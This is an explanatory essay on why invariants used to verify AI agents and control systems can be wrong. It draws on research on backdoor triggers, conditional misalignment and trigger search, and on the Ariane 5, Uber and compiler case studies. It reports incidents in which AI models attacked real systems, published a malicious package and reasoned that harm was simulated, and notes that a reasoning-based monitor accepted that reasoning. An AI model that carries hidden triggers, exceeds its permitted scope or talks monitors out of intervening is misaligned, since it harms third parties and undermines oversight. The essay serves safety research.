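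Inputs are even harder to bound for an *agent*, which is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Inputs therefore depend on earlier outputs, as they do for the braking car. An engineer can write an equation for one step of the car's physics and use it to calculate which inputs can come next, but nobody has an equation for how a website, a colleague or a newly written program will respond. After one unrestricted web search, the next input could be almost any public page. A call graph doesn't help either if the agent can write new code and run it.

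### An argument that nobody can certify alignment

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (March 2026) argues that no test can certify good behaviour over an unbounded range of inputs. The test takes an AI system and returns "aligned" or "unaligned". Ideally it would be *sound* (it never passes a misaligned system), *complete* (it never rejects an aligned one) and *tractable* (its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system). Agarwal argues that a test can have any two of these but not all three.

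One of the two supporting theorems shows that a sound and complete test has to solve an NP-hard problem for ReLU networks, and that the problem is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation, given enough memory. The undecidability follows from Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its outputs have a given property, unless that is true of all programs or of none.

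The other theorem concerns evidence, and Agarwal illustrates it with a simple classifier. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Two classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 respond differently only to inputs between those values, so a test that tries no input there cannot distinguish them. A sound test must then reject both, even though the first is aligned. With n test inputs, the test in the worst case rejects every aligned classifier in a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide. After 1,000 tests, that range is still about 0.0005 wide.

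This second theorem assumes that the tester can learn about the system only by trying inputs. An engineer who can read the classifier's threshold can compare it with 0.05 directly. The proofs about braking cars likewise covered infinitely many inputs without trying each one. Agarwal's definition lets a test take the system itself as input, so the theorem's proof fails for any test that also examines the weights.

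Agarwal's experiment used such a test. The network had two inputs and 32 ReLU units, and its output was supposed to be at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A method that calculates bounds proved this for up to 49 per cent of the square and was inconclusive for larger parts. Agarwal presents the failure as an instance of the theorem, but it could be explained by loose bounds or by a real fault in the network, which was right at only 95 per cent of the points on a test grid. Each unit switches on or off along one straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, so a computer could check every piece exactly.

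This criticism doesn't refute the theorem about computation, but the theorem's strongest form doesn't apply to most language models. Agarwal notes that a deployed model has a fixed limit on the length of its input and calculates with finite precision, so it cannot carry out every computation. Its behaviour is decidable in principle, although its 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts are too many to try. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) makes the same point about agents with a limited number of steps. If an agent has 10 tools with 100 possible settings each and makes one call per step, 20 steps allow 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ sequences of calls.

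Both theorems also concern tests that must work for every system. A program that always answers "no" is easy to verify, and developers could choose to build systems that are easier to verify. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses Agarwal's result to argue against general guarantees, but accepts that such worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Verification might still be hard for the systems people want. Großmann cites a proof that, for one idealised version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, checking even simple properties can require memory that grows exponentially.

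The last premise is that alignment requires good behaviour on every input. Agarwal agrees that a sound and tractable test becomes possible if an overseer asks only about a bounded region of expected inputs, although the test will sometimes be inconclusive. Bounding the inputs doesn't remove the NP-hardness, since Sälzer and Lange proved their result for inputs within given limits. Agarwal also expects that ensuring the region covers actual use will be harder than verifying behaviour within it. The region is an invariant, and text has no law of motion from which to derive it.

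### Searching over descriptions of inputs

One alternative is *adversarial training*, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, and developers train the model to behave better on them. This works only for inputs that the adversary can produce. The adversary cannot write out tomorrow's news, for example, even though the model will eventually read it.

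The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that the adversary could describe such an input instead of producing it. Hubinger (2019) developed the proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* while working with him at OpenAI. They call the description a *pseudo-input*, such as "a message containing news of a stock market crash". Christiano required that it be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which a bad model fails.

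The first condition rules out some descriptions. No model can behave well on "an input that would make this model want to kill everyone", because the description assumes the failure. Christiano would forbid such descriptions, but it is hard to draw the line. Hubinger instead weights each description by how likely it is to come up. If α is the description, the model's penalty is

P(an input in deployment fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α).

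The adversary looks for the α that makes this product largest. The product never exceeds the overall probability of unacceptable behaviour, because it includes only the bad cases that fit the description. The two are equal if the description covers every bad case, as "any input" does, but that description doesn't help locate them. A narrower description focuses on a particular weakness, where the second factor may be easier to judge.

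Hubinger proposes that an *amplified* version of the model estimate both factors. This could be the model working with people who have tools for examining it. If the model is deceptive, its amplified version may be too, so Hubinger suggests using an older version that the developers already trust.

### How a tiny first factor hides a grave second one

Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day. It occasionally gives dangerous advice about drug doses, and it behaves unacceptably in 99 per cent of conversations that contain a certain trigger. The overseer puts the chance that a conversation contains the trigger at 10⁻¹⁵, but the actual chance is one in a million.

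| Description | Chance that it occurs | Chance of unacceptable behaviour, given it | Product | Unacceptable conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a drug dose | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 10 a day |
| Trigger, as estimated | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in 28,000 years |
| Trigger, in fact | 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 99 a day |

The adversary would report the drug question, and the developers would work on the smaller problem. A perfect estimate of the second factor would not help, because that factor is at most 1 and the first is off by a factor of a billion. Calling an input infeasible sets the first factor to zero, so the second has no effect. The product also leaves out severity, so a rude reply and an attack on a power station count equally if both are "unacceptable".

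Hubinger requires the estimates to be well calibrated but allows considerable uncertainty about most descriptions, so admitting uncertainty is much safer than confidently estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. However, the probability that an input occurs can change after it is estimated. Someone who learns of a trigger may send it on purpose, and an agent that searches the web may come across it through its own actions. An overseer can limit the damage by separately recording the probability of bad behavior given the input, so that a value of 0.99 stays visible even when the product of the two probabilities is negligible.

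Testing can replace these estimates if test inputs are drawn in the same way as real ones. Suppose a model misbehaves at random with an unknown probability, and every probability was equally plausible before testing. Hubinger calculates that after n tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in m uses is m/(m + n + 1). After a million such tests, the chance is 1 per cent for 10,000 uses and 99 per cent for 100 million. A model that misbehaves in response to a trigger can do much worse than this, because the tests may never contain the trigger.

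### Can an adversary find what a model can recognise?

Christiano's example of a trigger is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A model could check a proposed factorisation with one multiplication and misbehave only if the factors are correct. To trigger the misbehaviour, the adversary would have to find the factors, which nobody is publicly known to have done. Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, reported on 30 November that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim to have factored the number, but that no public evidence supported the claim.

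A model can therefore recognise some inputs that no adversary can build, which is a serious objection to adversarial training. Letting the adversary describe an input instead of building it partly answers this objection. For example, an adversary can write "a message containing the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. The overseer then has to predict how the model would respond to a message she cannot show it. Hubinger argues that only conditions the model can test for affect its behaviour. If the model contains a step that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, a sufficiently good inspection of its internals would reveal that step.

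This moves the difficulty to the inspection. Hubinger calls transparency the core problem and thinks the approach is unlikely to succeed without transparency tools. The overseer can withhold approval from any model she doesn't understand, so she doesn't have to prove that a bad model is bad. But she does need at least one useful model that she understands well enough to approve.

Hubinger also considers a trigger that might not exist, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then an open problem. An adversary could not show that any input fit this description. An overseer might reasonably have dismissed it as infeasible, and for years no input would have contradicted her. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026. The proof has 17 million lines,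 and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. The invariant "no input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" became false that day, without any change to the model.

### Plausible text as a limit on the search

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving, Joseph Bloom and Tomek Korbak posed a more concrete version of the problem. Suppose an agent writes honest code in one context but would insert a security flaw in another. They asked whether someone who has the first context can find the second. Checking a proposed context is easy, because running the model on it reveals the flaw. Finding the context probably requires access to the model's internals, and they knew of no method that worked.

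They accept that building a whole bad context may be harder than knowing that one exists, as with the factors of RSA-2048. They don't expect such cases to be most of the problem in practice, and argue that solving only the others would remove a lot of risk. Working on the others first is a reasonable research priority, but an overseer still has no grounds for assuming that her own model lacks a trigger of the harder kind.

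Another objection is that the search can succeed too easily. With enough optimisation, an attacker can get almost any model to produce almost any output. If every model behaves badly in some context, finding one such context is weak evidence that this model is worse than others. A natural reply is to restrict the search to text that might plausibly occur, or to contexts that the model could reach without an attacker's help.

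Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, a set of tests presented at a conference in 2026, use fluency as a stand-in for plausibility. They measure it by *cross-entropy*, which is lower when a language model finds the text easier to predict. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, the cross-entropy is

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n.

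The researchers accept text that scores between 3 and 9, the range they observed in human writing. With natural logarithms, this range corresponds to a typical probability between about 5 per cent and one in 8,000 per token. The measure had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings of a sample of texts.

The benchmark includes ten models with a hidden behaviour and a known trigger. Some of them answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contains a password. EPO, a search method that replaces tokens to strengthen the behaviour while penalising unnatural text, recovered a one-token password in 5.1 per cent of cases but never recovered a password of two or three tokens. It changes one token at a time, and a partly correct password gives no sign of progress. EPO also never recovered the trigger of a model that answers wrongly when a system log contains signs that someone is auditing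 the model.

Better information about the model's internals made a large difference. The researchers used known examples of the audit trigger to train a *probe*, a simple detector that reads the model's internal values. Using EPO to search for text that activates the probe brought out the wrong answers in nearly 100 per cent of cases. An auditor who does not already know the trigger cannot train this probe, but the result suggests that finding the right internal signal is a large part of the difficulty.

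Fluency is a weak invariant for an audit. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours generic sentences and repeated words, and that it depends on which language model calculates it. In one test, EPO changed a story about a healthcare plan to make "rash" a more likely next word. It produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles, which made the model treat "rash" as a skin condition.

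The measure can exclude inputs that do occur. A long string of random digits scores about 2.3 if a model reads one digit at a time, since each digit has a probability of one in ten. That is below the lower limit of 3, so a search with these limits would reject a message containing only the factors of RSA-2048. Attackers can also send gibberish that no ordinary user would write. The restriction suits an overseer looking for accidental failures, but she needs a separate search, without the fluency limit, for deliberate attacks.

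### Models that pass the standard questions

Even ordinary text can reveal behaviour that a standard test misses. Earlier research found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. This is called *emergent misalignment*. Several remedies, such as mixing in harmless examples, usually make the bad answers disappear from standard tests.

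In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with prompts that resembled the harmful training data. They asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. For the models trained on insecure code, they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. For models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, they added a note about preparing class materials.

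| Training data | Model | Bad answers, standard questions | Bad answers, with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

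The cue about class materials brought out the same broad misbehaviour that the remedy had seemed to remove, in answers about more than code. For example, a model given the cue and asked for its views on gender roles replied that women belong in the kitchen.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The resulting model gave no bad answers to the standard questions, which didn't ask about fish. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of the answers were bad. A user could plausibly mention a fishing trip, so no sensible invariant would exclude that input.

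Hubinger's penalty shows how much such a gap can matter. Suppose 1 per cent of real prompts ask for a Python string. For the GPT-4o model in the first row, the product is 0.01 × 0.223, or about two bad answers per thousand prompts. Collecting more answers to the eight standard questions would not reveal this, because none of the questions contains the cue.

Some triggers are very hard to guess. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every example. The instruction was meant to explain the odd answers so that the model wouldn't give them elsewhere. The trained models nearly always gave their name as Hitler with the instruction and almost never did without it. They also gave that name at a substantial rate with the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters",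 even though it means the opposite.

Dubiński and colleagues conclude that a tester who doesn't know the harmful training data is unlikely to guess the cues. A developer who has the data can use its topics and formats to choose descriptions to test, but she still has to know which examples were harmful. The experiments were small, used no reinforcement learning and relied mostly on models that are now old. Some forms of training reduced the problem. When the training examples for DeepSeek-V3.1 included written reasoning, bad answers under the original instruction fell from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent.

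### Limiting what an agent can do

An overseer who cannot bound an agent's inputs may still be able to bound its actions. The model only writes commands, and separate software carries them out. Suppose that software has only three tools, which read a fixed set of files, search those files and save a draft. An engineer can prove that the agent never pays anyone by checking that no payment has been made at the start and that none of the tools can make one. These two checks make "the agent has made no payment" an inductive invariant, so it holds for any prompt and any number of steps. The proof does not involve the language model, so it stays valid when the developer replaces the model.

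This does not conflict with Rice's theorem. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) points out that no analysis can decide, for every program, whether it uses only approved services. A gate in front of the services doesn't need to decide this in advance, because it checks each call as it arrives and refuses any not on the list. The contents of the tool list are also a fact about how the system is built. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, so some facts about its construction remain decidable.

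*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites a result by Ray that describes exactly which policies a gate can enforce. Each violation must happen at a definite point in the sequence of calls, and the gate must be able to determine whether the sequence so far is still acceptable. "Never spend more than £1,000 in total" qualifies because the gate can keep a running total and refuse any call that would exceed the limit. "Answer every customer eventually" does not qualify because the agent could always answer later. "Never cause harm" fails because the gate has no reliable way to detect harm.

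The gate also has to keep a record of earlier calls. An agent might have permission to read a confidential file and permission to send email, and leak the file by doing one after the other. A gate that checks each call separately would allow both, but with a record it can block outside email once the agent has read the file.

General-purpose tools can make other limits ineffective. If an agent can run any code on a computer with an open internet connection, removing its email tool excludes very little, because the agent can write a program that sends email. The limit has to apply to the network connection or to the passwords the agent holds. An instruction in the prompt does not enforce a limit. In a 2026 incident that Großmann describes, agents kept attacking outside infrastructure after noting that this was beyond the intended scope.

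Permission limits are much better at ruling out particular outcomes than at reducing the number of cases to inspect. Cutting the earlier agent from 10 tools to three still leaves 300²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁴⁹, sequences of 20 calls. If none of the three tools can make a payment, no sequence contains one, but an overseer who worries about anything the tools can do still has far too many sequences to inspect.

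The permitted actions can still do harm. Großmann cites research arguing that fixed policies either let through attacks that manipulate an agent's context or block legitimate requests. For example, a forged message can trick an assistant that is allowed to email colleagues into sending a file to the wrong one, and the gate allows the call because emailing colleagues is permitted. Even a tool that seems only to read can send information out. A web search sends the query to another company's server, and the query could include a password.

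## How does a wrong invariant hide dangerous behaviour?

The proof that an agent never pays anyone depends on a list of its tools. If the list leaves out a tool that can make payments, the engineer will still complete the proof, because she checks only the tools on the list. Other wrong invariants stay hidden in the same way. The solver and any tests generated from the invariant never cover the cases it wrongly excludes, and a colleague who checks the proof will find no mistake in it.

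A solver can detect assumptions that contradict each other, but most wrong invariants are consistent, and the solver has no information about the world to check them against.

A wrong invariant can also lead people to leave out a safeguard. If engineers believe a value can never get too large, they may not write code to handle the case where it does. The system then has no protection in the same region that nobody inspected.

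### The braking car with a false figure

The invariant for the braking car, d ≥ v²/16, relies on the car being able to brake at 8 m/s². Suppose the true figure is 5 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet. A car closing at 40 m/s with a gap of 100 metres just satisfies the invariant, since 40²/16 = 100. The overseer has checked that the network brakes fully in this state. According to her proof, the car stops closing just as the gap reaches zero.

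In fact the car needs 40²/(2 × 5) = 160 metres. The table shows what happens if it brakes as hard as it can.

| Time (s) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Gap the invariant requires (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 80.6 | 87.9 |
| 1 | 35 | 62.5 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 56.3 |
| 3 | 25 | 2.5 | 39.1 |
| 3.1 | 24.5 | 0 | 37.5 |

The car leaves the invariant as soon as it starts to brake, and it hits the car ahead at √(40² − 2 × 5 × 100) ≈ 24.5 m/s. Every state between the start and the collision lies outside the invariant, so nobody has inspected the network's response to any of them. The table assumes that the network keeps braking. A network that stopped braking after half a second would have passed the same audit, but the car would hit at 37.5 m/s, with more than twice the energy.

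The early readings give little warning because they are close to the proof's predictions. After half a second, the closing speed is 37.5 m/s instead of the predicted 36 m/s, and the gap is 80.6 metres instead of 81. Gentler driving gives no warning at all. At 20 m/s with a gap of 60 metres, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs only 40 metres, so a test driver could repeat that manoeuvre thousands of times without a collision.

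The false figure also spoils the part of the audit the overseer carried out. If the gap lies between v²/16 and v²/10, the state satisfies the invariant, but the car can no longer stop in time. Such states make up about 14 per cent of the state space used earlier, which covers gaps up to 200 metres and speeds up to 50 m/s. The overseer inspected these states and passed the network because she also used 8 m/s² to judge its responses.

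### Why invariants turn out to be wrong

Some invariants are *false from the start*, such as the learned rule that excluded TCP packets without flags, or a call graph that omits a call. Evidence against such an invariant often already exists, but the person who writes the invariant may not have seen it.

Other invariants are *true until someone reuses or changes the system*. An engineer might measure 8 m/s² on a car, and a colleague might later install the same controller in a loaded lorry. The controller and the proof are unchanged, so a review of software changes alone will not find the problem.

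An invariant can also *depend on the component under audit*. Suppose engineers record thousands of trips with an old network that brakes early. They notice that the gap never falls below 30 metres at high closing speeds, and they use this as an invariant when they audit a new network that brakes late. The new network's late braking then takes the car into the states that the audit excluded. Unlike the inductive proof for the braking car, the recorded trips do not show that the new network's actions preserve the invariant.

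Finally, an attacker may be able to break an invariant that has held only by chance. An overseer may find that inputs almost never violate it in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows which inputs it excludes can send one every time.

### Ariane 5: a number that could not get too large

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds after lift-off. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry board, traces the loss to the failed conversion of a single number. The rocket measured its own movement with two identical units, which engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Software in each unit converted a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, into a 16-bit whole number. The value rose above 32,767, the largest such number possible, so the conversion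 failed and the unit shut down.

The designers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and project partners at several contractual levels agreed.

The claim was true for Ariane 4, because horizontal bias could not reach the limit on that rocket's path while the software was running. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast, which made the claim false for any flight along the new path. Even the original claim had weak support, since Lions found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to analyse the unprotected variables.

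The software aligned the unit before launch and was not needed in flight. On earlier Ariane rockets it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the software would match the earlier rockets'. The alignment software failed about ten seconds before it was due to switch itself off.

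The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit on that path and its tests could not expose the error. Engineers also ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, but since a decision in 1992 they had used software models instead of the real units, partly because they regarded the units as already fully qualified. Reviewers had little chance of noticing the assumption because the source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. Lions describes the assumption as "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

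The backup unit gave no protection because it ran the same software and relied on the same assumption. It failed first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. Each unit was designed to shut down after any error. This made sense for a random hardware fault, which would probably affect only one unit, but here it shut down two units with working hardware. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

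Investigators recovered both units and read their memories. They then reproduced the failure by running the software in a simulation with the actual flight path. Lions concludes that a ground test with simulated signals for the predicted flight would have exposed the failure before launch.

### Tempe: pedestrians outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an experimental driving system from Uber struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a place with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

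The driving system predicted where each object would go partly from its type. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a pedestrian's measured speed and direction that she would cross, but only if it continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

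That never happened in Tempe. The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her moving across the road. It usually predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

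The NTSB does not record why the designers left out people who cross elsewhere, but some facts could have made the omission seem reasonable. Arizona law forbids crossing outside a crosswalk between neighbouring junctions with traffic lights, and signs near the crash site told pedestrians not to cross there. Crash records for that stretch of road showed no pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and in the company's list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, none of its cars had hit a pedestrian.

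But this was a rule about how people should behave, and they often broke it. Uber's own operators, who sat in the cars to take over in an emergency, told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians during tests. The company even used motorised dummies to train them for such encounters. The assumption was therefore false from the start, and one part of the company had evidence of this that another part did not build into the software.

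The designers did not account for jaywalking, and nobody had to declare an invariant for that to happen. A reader of the declared operating range would not have found the omission, because the range listed routes, speeds, weather and road conditions but not jaywalking. The NTSB lists inadequate safety risk assessment among the crash's contributing factors. At the time, Uber had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

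The jaywalking assumption was one of several causes. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the car had no rule for choosing between their braking commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash. When Uber's software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. By then it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, so it started only a gradual slowdown.

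That limit also shows how a false braking figure can get into an audit. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², but the software limited braking to 7 m/s². An engineer who used the brakes' capability instead of the software's limit would underestimate the stopping distance at 45 miles per hour by more than 6 metres.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere and keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. The company then simulated the crash using a newer version with these and other changes. It reported that the car would have classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

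### Compilers that delete safety checks

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and drops any part it can prove unnecessary. The C programming language leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as dividing by zero or adding two numbers whose sum is too large to store. Its rules let the compiler assume that no program ever performs such an operation. In *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013) studied the safety checks that compilers remove because of this assumption.

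Suppose a programmer wants to make sure that x + 100 is not too large to store. On most machines an oversized sum wraps around to a negative number, so she writes "if x + 100 is less than x, report an error". In ordinary arithmetic, x + 100 is never less than x, so the condition can be true only if the sum is too large. The compiler assumes that this does not happen and deletes the check. The program then handles an oversized sum without reporting an error.

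Wang and colleagues express the compiler's reasoning as a satisfiability question. R(x) means that input x reaches a given piece of code, and Δ(x) means that x triggers no undefined operation. A compiler may delete the code if no x satisfies both R(x) and Δ(x). If no x satisfies R(x), the code is unreachable and deleting it is harmless. If some inputs satisfy R(x) but all of them violate Δ(x), the deletion depends entirely on the invariant Δ, which nobody has proved for the program.

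The assumption is part of the language standard, and it lets compilers produce faster programs by leaving out needless checks. Compiler writers argue that a program that performs an undefined operation is already faulty. Wang and colleagues agree that the programmers made mistakes, but say the mistakes are subtle and the compilers go too far.

Reviewers can easily miss the problem because the source code still contains the check. Tests may miss it too, since a program can work with optimisation switched off and fail in the released version. KLEE, a tool that generates test cases automatically, treats an oversized sum as wrapping around, so it would show the check working even though the compiler gcc removes it.

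The researchers exposed such cases with a tool called STACK, which runs the solver query twice, first without Δ and then with it. It reports any code that the compiler could remove only by using Δ. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs that the tool found in the Linux kernel and other programs. The tool also found at least one such piece of code in 3,471 (40 per cent) of Debian's 8,575 packages with C or C++ code. Not every case is a security hole, and some of the checks were redundant anyway.

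A developer could lose many of these checks by installing a newer compiler, even without changing the program. When Wang and colleagues tried six typical checks, the 2001 version of gcc deleted one of them and the 2013 version deleted five. STACK reported 68 cases in the database program Postgres. The researchers classed 26 of them as "time bombs", meaning that no compiler they had tested would delete them yet.

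In another Postgres fault, a change of processor had a similar effect. Dividing −2⁶³ by −1 gives 2⁶³, one more than the largest signed 64-bit integer. The developers tested this division in 2006 and concluded that it "seemed OK". Wang and colleagues believe the developers used a 32-bit processor, where the result wraps around harmlessly. On a 64-bit processor of the same family, the division instruction halts the program before it reaches the overflow check, which comes after the division.

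If both numbers were random 64-bit values, the pair that triggers this fault would come up once in 2¹²⁸ divisions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so ordinary use would never reveal it. But an attacker who can send the database a query can crash the server just by typing the two numbers.

### Cybersecurity tests with real targets

Before releasing its Claude models, the AI developer Anthropic tests how well they can break into computers. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. In 2026, Claude models in such exercises broke into the systems of real organisations. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents. In September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth and reassessed the first three.

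The testers assumed the models could not reach any real system. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the environment, built by an outside partner called Irregular, was misconfigured, which left the internet connection open. The July account attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew the connection was open.

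The assumption probably seemed safe because most exercises of this kind have no internet connection. Anthropic adds that a test range containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk. The company also ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained.

In July, Anthropic said that the two companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs live, and reviewing the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic does not say that nobody reviewed the transcripts, or that reviewers ignored real targets because they thought them impossible, so neither conclusion is justified. It does say that its tests of model behaviour had a gap, because none of its cybersecurity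 exercises had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no intended solution within its scope.

The incidents were discovered because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and within another day it had found the three incidents. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. The first search missed a set of transcripts, so the fourth incident, from January, was not found until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

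OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The environment's isolation therefore depended on what the models under test were able to do. The Claude models used a connection that was already open, so the testers' assumption that the environment was isolated was false before any model did anything.

The open connection let the models reach real systems, but it does not excuse everything they did there. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. The September assessment faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for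 being willing to risk harm to finish the task.

In the most worrying example, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

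Other models behaved differently under the same false assumption. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it, because the fictional target had the same name. An internal research model broke into one company's system and stopped when it realised the system was real. But in most reruns it continued the attack, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped the first time by luck.

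The same conduct can occur without the testers' mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. In that case, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it also took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the original incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

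## How can a wrong invariant be caught in time?

To catch a wrong invariant, an overseer needs evidence that does not depend on the invariant being true. The monitors that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident relied instead on the model's own reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. A physical machine provides independent evidence whenever it moves, because its sensors can show whether it moved as predicted from the proof.

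### Checking each step against the model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives runtime monitors from the safety proof. Its main example is a water tank whose level must never rise above m. A controller reads the level x at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. In the model, the level after t seconds is x + ft. The controller may choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε, since a larger flow could overfill the tank before the next reading.

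An engineer could simply monitor whether the level is above m, but that alarm comes after the tank has overflowed. Monitoring the invariant is also too late, because the proof guarantees nothing once the system has left it. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model can explain the step from one reading to the next. If x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are the new level, the flow and the time since the last reading, the monitor checks that

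−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

A theorem prover derives this formula. It starts from the claim that some run of the model leads from the old reading to the new one, and simplifies the claim as far as it can. It leaves whatever it cannot prove in advance as arithmetic for the machine to check during use. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every step passes the check, it meets the safety requirement at every reading. Writing such a formula by hand is error-prone. For example, an engineer might wrongly require t⁺ = 0 because the model resets its clock before each step.

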